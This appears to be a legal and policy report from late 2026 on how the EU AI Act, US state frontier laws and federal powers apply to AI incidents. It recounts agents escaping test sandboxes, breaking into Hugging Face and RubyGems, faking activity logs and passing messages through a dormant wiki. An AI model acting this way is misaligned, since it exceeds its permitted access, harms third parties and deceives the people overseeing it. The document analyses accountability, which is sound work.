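| Enter business premises in the EU | Not expressly granted | Yes |
| Order a company to preserve data | Not expressly granted | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties | Mentioned but not expressly granted | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Require withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |

A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million, so the daily penalty for a system could reach €5 million. If the same company refused access to a model, it could face a single fine of up to about €1.1 billion, however long it refused. The Commission could make a new request and fine the company again if it still refused, but it would have to repeat the procedure each time.

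The power to order a company to preserve data would be especially useful after an incident, because the developer holds the logs. Without it, the AI Office has to request the logs quickly and hope that the developer has kept them. A fine for an incomplete answer discourages deliberate deletion but does not recover deleted logs.

The AI Office might use its stronger powers over a product such as ChatGPT to learn about the model inside it. It may use information from such an investigation "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. But EU courts do not let an authority use an inspection as a pretext for investigating something else. The AI Office can also inspect premises only in the EU, while the American developers keep much of the evidence about their models in the United States. And many of the duties for high-risk systems do not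 apply until December 2027 or later, so there are fewer breaches to investigate for now.

The procedure for AI systems is also unfinished. The Commission has drafted a separate regulation on time limits and access to the file. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

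### Staffing and the pace of enforcement

The AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. In late September the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, as Uuk reports. Either figure means fewer than two people for each of the 21 companies that had fully signed the Code of Practice, though not all of them have a model with systemic risk. The AI Office has other staff and can bring in outside experts, but the unit still has to review safety frameworks, incident reports and Model Reports while preparing evaluations that may end up in court.

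Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission on 18 May that the AI Office's resources did not appear to match its tasks. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The Digital Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The AI Office can therefore cite this requirement in budget negotiations, but the provision does not guarantee it any money.

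After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Axel Voss, a German member from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission worked too slowly for AI. The New York Times also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation.

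In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for assessing compliance and helping developers to improve. It planned to continue or intensify these talks after 2 August, and to use its formal powers where the talks were not sufficient. It also said it had built the structures and expertise needed to use those powers. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

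Dialogue is a sensible way to start when the duties are new and vague. A developer may correct a mistake in weeks if it does not have to defend itself against a fine. But talks leave little public evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has obtained real changes. The AI Office had been holding talks for months before the 2026 break-ins. They may have prevented other incidents, but the break-ins suggest that the talks gave the AI Office limited insight into how developers isolated models during tests.

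In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", as Stanciuc reported. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow for the Commission. Under the DSA, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

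However, a developer may replace a model within two years. A fine can still punish the developer for how it handled the old model, and may make it more careful with the next one. Withdrawing a model works only while people are still using it, so the Commission would have to act much faster than it did against X.

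## Whether EU law reaches a model that is still being tested

If the Commission opens a case over the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably argue that the AI Act did not apply, because every break-in happened during a test. The Act excludes most testing done before a model reaches the market. No court has ruled on how far this exclusion goes, and the experts interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) disagree about it.

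### The two exclusions

Both exclusions are in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. AI Act Explorer's *Article 2* marks the July 2026 changes and shows none to either exclusion.

Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats "product-oriented research" separately. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would count as scientific research, but a model that helps a company improve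 its training methods would not. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, accepts that size is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on a huge scale.

This exclusion probably does not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because a general-purpose model that a company means to sell or to use in building its products does not exist solely for science.

Article 2(8) is a better defence. It excludes from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The work must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

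The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose and outside the laboratory, to gather data and verify that the system conforms to the Act. An example would be a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on consenting patients. A hacking test that spilled over onto other people's servers fits the definition poorly, even though an agent loose on the internet is certainly in the real world. However, *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that the line between laboratory and real-world testing is often blurred.

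The Commission could reply that it would be perverse to regulate a developer that plans a real-world test but exempt one that runs it by mistake, and EU judges give weight to a law's purpose. But the exception for real-world testing only removes an exclusion, so the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model in the first place.

### The case against EU reach

The companies would argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins because they happened in testing, which the Act excludes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

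Other parts of the Act support him. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and under Recital 97 the developer's obligations begin when the model is marketed. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the sale and supply of products. The exclusion is also sensible policy, because a developer has to find out whether a model can hack before selling it, and penalising such tests might lead to fewer of them.

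But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes only tests done before a model reaches the market, and developers also test models they already sell. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU when the test took place, the exclusion did not apply.

### Does the exclusion end when a model gets out?

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer from Scannell's, which 黃 also reports. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but the Act could apply once a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market. Hugging Face met that condition because it serves customers in the EU.

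This rule is hard to find in the Act. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion ends when a company markets a model or puts it into service, and both mean supplying the model for use. When OpenAI's agents broke out, OpenAI had not supplied anything to anyone. EU competition law lets the Commission act on conduct abroad that has substantial effects in the Union, but the AI Act contains no general rule of this kind. The nearest provision, Article 2(1)(c), applies to foreign companies when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". It covers systems rather than models, and it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in uses the intruder's output.

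Gori draws a comparison with the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach is more sensible, but it requires a duty to take precautions before the escape, and the official's argument does not establish one.

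### Duties that begin before release

The Commission has another argument that does cover a model still being tested. It told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had reported this position a year earlier, so it predates the summer's incidents.

The Act gives considerable support to the Commission's view that it covers models still being tested. The duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development, and a developer may have to notify the Commission under Article 52 before training begins. Under the Code of Practice, a company may continue developing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

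Under Recital 97, the duties start when the model reaches the market. They can still cover development if release triggers duties that extend back to how the company developed the model. A developer that sold a model after testing it carelessly would then have to answer for the testing, while one that scrapped the model would not. Pistillo also treats the early duties for a model within the Act's scope as a separate question from whether a purely internal model is within its scope at all. Treating release as the trigger is probably the best reading, because it leaves Article 2(8) with something to exclude and gives effect to the word "development" in Article 55.

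The Commission already seems to have taken the broad view that the Act can apply to a model in testing. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed the incident report that the Act required. That would make sense only if the Act can cover an incident in testing. However, the acknowledgment is not a formal finding against OpenAI, and a court would not have to agree with the Commission's view.

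OpenAI did file a report about another incident, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not disclose the date of the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Filing the report was not an admission that the Act required one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident does not clearly fall into either category.

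### A failure of risk assessment

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The company would then be in breach for failing to judge what its model might do, rather than for running the test.

This argument is strongest for a model already on sale. If a test shows that the model can escape a closed environment, the developer has learned something about the product its customers are using and has to reconsider its risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the Commission could check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. A company that changed nothing could be in breach even if the Act excluded the test itself.

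The argument also helps the Commission with timing. Its power to fine developers began on 2 August, after the two companies' break-ins, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. Both companies would therefore have grounds to contest a fine for a test in July or earlier. A fine for a poor risk assessment that remained in use after 2 August would be legally safer.

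The companies could reply that deciding how to isolate a test is part of testing, so the Act excludes it too. This reply is stronger for Anthropic, because its misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access was a mistake in setting up particular tests and does not by itself show that Anthropic misjudged a model it was selling. But a good risk assessment would still have to address the Claude model that identified its target as real and carried on.

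### Four variations on the facts

**A model that never reaches the market.** According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI never sells that model or builds it into a product, the Commission's position is weak, because the escape alone does not place the model on the market and the duties triggered by release never arise. The Commission would have to rely on the rules about internal use or base its case on GPT-5.6 Sol.

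If a new version of a model already on sale comes from the same pre-training run as the earlier version, the Commission regards the model as already on the market, so in its view Article 2(8) no longer excludes tests of the new version. The developer could object that product safety law often treats a substantially changed product as a new one. The Commission's rule could also help the developer, because a new version of an older model may share that model's extended deadline of August 2027.

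In the case the official described, the victim has customers in the EU. This matters a great deal if the Act applies because of an incident's effects in Europe, but less if the breach is a poor risk assessment, because the quality of the assessment does not depend on whose server the model entered.

If the victim has no connection to the EU, the official's argument fails, because nothing has happened on the EU market. The Commission could still use the incident as evidence that the developer had misjudged a model it sells in Europe. It would have to link the failure to a systemic risk "at Union level", as Article 55 requires, but a model that can break into a company outside the EU can presumably do the same inside it.

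### The Commission's requests so far

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first round of formal requests in an interview, without naming the recipients. She said some developers had not received one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reports. The others were external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She repeated the last two in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She added there that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests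 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

In its October requests, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. In a second round in November, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers would help the Commission with either of its main theories, effects in the EU or poor risk assessment, so the questions don't show which it prefers.

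At a press briefing on 25 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both. The second set of answers had arrived the day before. 黃 reports that Regnier declined to say how many incidents the companies had disclosed.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission had not announced any as of 6 December. It has not found either company in breach of the Act, and opening proceedings would not mean that it had.

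In an open letter to EU leaders, several non-profits and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urge the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. But removal would do little about an unreleased model. Pandit notes that a developer can also say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to clarify what precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problem.

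### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released, including those that help design or train the next generation. The Act does not expressly mention this internal use, and both sides of the debate rely on Recital 97.

Pistillo argues that the Act could cover these models even if their developers never sell them. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", which could include giving a coding agent to its own engineers in Paris. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

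However, Recital 97 also exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not cover internal use unless it fails one of these conditions. This is the safer reading for most office tasks, such as summarising meetings.

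Frontier developers have less reason to be reassured. A model may well be essential to a commercial chatbot service if it writes the chatbot's code or checks its answers for dangerous content. A model that reads personal information in someone else's database may affect people's rights, even if its developer never intended to release it.

The Court of Justice has rejected a narrow view of supply before. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish county argued that it had never put a defective fluid into circulation, because one of its hospitals had made the fluid and another had used it to prepare a kidney for transplant. The Court held that using the fluid to treat a patient counted as putting it into circulation. The case is only an analogy because it concerned product liability. It helps the Commission mainly where an internal model supports a service to customers.

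Location may limit the Act's reach more than any of this. If only engineers in San Francisco use the model, the company has not put it into service "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company shared the system's research results with staff in Europe. But that would again depend on the provision about the output of AI systems, which would not clearly trigger Article 55's duties on models. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally.

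## State laws in the United States and the attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but on 6 December 2026 only California's was in force. All three laws require large developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. The federal government has been trying since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Congress could override all three laws but has not done so.

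### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Canadian company in the earlier example, which used 6 × 10^25 operations, would have duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

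| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its own framework |
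| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

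The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Among other things, the company must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights.

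The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

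### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

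The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The act also excludes deception, but only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this exclusion too broadly when it says that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state could therefore have argued that the attack was an incident of the fourth kind,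 although it would also have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

### Holding developers to their own promises

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier version that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. But a large developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Companies made similar promises under the Seoul commitments, but nobody could enforce them.

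Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify". The companies know the most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. A framework can also change as fast as the technology does, without a legislative vote. According to the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

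However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition may explain this better than SB 53 does, but the act gives the companies no reason to restore those promises.

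Vague wording in a developer's own framework also protects it. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). To settle the dispute, a court would have had to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had drafted. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Fortune (2026) that it was investigating. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

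California may yet set the required level of safety itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow, with independent testing throughout a model's development. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These proposals are not yet binding.

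### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to SB 53, and the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

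New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But New York appears to have adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, judging by IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If New York officials interpret the definition as California's did, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not be reportable there either.

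The more important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules to implement it. Large developers must file disclosure statements with this office and pay for its work, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia entry. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power to make rules. New York's office could specify how detailed a framework has to be, which would make vague promises harder to defend.

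AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It attributes all enforcement to the Department of Financial Services, but the law firm Davis Polk, which is more likely to be right, says the department shares that job with the state's attorney general.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act is the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January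 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

### Does a $1 million penalty deter?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the lowest that could count as "large". Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so it took in $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $10.5 billion for a company of that size.

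A company that cares only about money will break a promise if:

p × F < G

Here p is the chance of having to pay, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion expects a new model to raise revenue by 1%, or about $3.8 million a week. If it skips a safety test that would have delayed the release by a week, it gains $3.8 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win, one maximum penalty would take back only about a quarter of that gain.

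The act does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day separately, a month-long breach could cost $30 million, but the act does not require this. The penalty alone is therefore too small to deter a leading developer.

A lawsuit can also harm a company by exposing internal documents and leading to a public finding that it broke its safety promises. The duty to publish may matter more than the penalty, since watchdogs, journalists and plaintiffs can compare what a developer wrote with what it did. But SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general ask a court to make a developer change its conduct, and California has turned to older laws for that.

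### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code. Section 3494 allows public officials to end a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with the rights of the community at large. The caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could still bring that law into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

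The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If a company withholds subpoenaed material, the state has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

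Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His reply is somewhat persuasive on whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not very persuasive on whether it misled people.

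The unfair competition claim could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53 would. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million under this law and a related false advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties covered about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

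The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for the cost of dealing with lead paint in people's homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was harmful. This may be why the complaint puts so much weight on what OpenAI knew. But the lead paint was already on the walls, while much of the danger California alleges would come from future escapes. Courts in other states have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, partly because it thought legislators should set such policy.

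States without a frontier law can bring cases like this too. Iowa and at least 15 other states, including Texas and Florida, have told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident, according to Forkast. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, Boone reports. Four non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November, seeking a freeze on frontier development, according to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*.

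### What an executive order can do

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. Congress can write a clause that bars states from regulating a subject, or a court can find that a company could not obey both the state and federal rules. A federal agency can also pre-empt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

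An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. The president can use one to tell the Justice Department which laws to challenge, but it cannot repeal SB 53 or excuse a developer from following it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about executive orders on their own, and about agencies unless Congress has given them authority over the subject.

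President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It contains four main instructions:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify state laws it considers onerous and, as far as federal law allows, withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC must consider measures that could pre-empt state laws.
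- The president's advisers must draft legislation for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

The task force still has to persuade judges, and one of its main arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Like that law, SB 53 does not favour Californian companies over others.

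A free speech challenge has a better chance, because SB 53 forces companies to publish their views on risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech. California would reply that a developer's report describes its own product, as a safety label does. That reply worked, at least provisionally, when xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claimed the law violated its free speech rights and would expose trade secrets, but a federal judge refused to suspend it because the company had not shown it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reported.

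The president's power to set conditions on federal funding is also limited, because Congress controls federal spending. An appeals court held in 2018 that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies unless Congress authorised it. A state that depends on federal money might still soften its law rather than spend years in court.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado "the test case". xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI Act, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also challenged the act. The dispute has little bearing on SB 53, because the Colorado act dealt with decisions such as hiring. But Colorado later decided to replace the act, which suggests that federal pressure may work without a final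 judgment, although the state's legislators had their own reasons to revise an unpopular law.

### Pre-emption proposals in Congress

Unlike the order, an act of Congress could override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In June 2026 the White House and Congress were discussing a deal that would limit some state AI laws in exchange for support for child safety legislation, but no text existed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Congress had not enacted such a deal by 6 December.

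The effect on state laws like California's could depend on the wording of any future preemption clause. A clause that displaced only state laws written for AI would remove SB 53 but leave the Unfair Competition Law. A broader clause might also block claims under general law. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on cigarette warnings barred some damages claims by smokers, because a court award can regulate a company much as a statute does.

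SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers report incidents under a federal system that is at least as strict, even if that system is set out only in guidance. A developer that opted into the federal system and then ignored it would violate SB 53, so California could enforce federal guidance that no federal agency can.

### One national rule or many state laws

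Supporters of a national rule argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so separate laws add cost without adding safety. Levi and colleagues warn of a growing "patchwork" of laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed those laws partly because they could fragment regulation. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better. A strict Californian rule also raises a democratic objection, because it affects people across the country who cannot vote there.

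For now, the state laws differ little. New York and Illinois copied most of their laws from California's, and a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have established "a de facto national compliance standard".

The states' main argument is that Congress has not acted. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ziosi says California's experience can give Congress evidence about what works. OpenAI has called its support for stronger state law "reverse federalism",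 according to the technology blogger Goryachev, though it also wants Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

People can support a national rule without wanting Congress to override state laws first. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as it often does in environmental law. If it instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would again be constrained only by their own voluntary promises.

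The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if California adopted its November recommendations. Developers can publish the same framework in every state, but they cannot easily obey a Californian order to shut down a model while continuing to serve everyone else. California would then be deciding for the whole country, possibly without the classified intelligence that federal agencies have about the threat.

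## What the US federal government can compel without a frontier AI statute

As of 6 December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to test an advanced model, publish a safety framework or report an incident. Ordinary criminal law still applies, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only intentional break-ins, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face's computers. The executive branch therefore relies on testing agreements and on older powers over defence production, federal purchasing and exports.

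### Testing by consent

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. Under the first agreements, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI needs no permission to test models with public weights, and in 2025 it evaluated several by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

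The agreements rest on NIST's general authority to do research with companies. A court could enforce a confidentiality promise in one of them, but it could not force a developer that had ended its agreement to hand over its next model.

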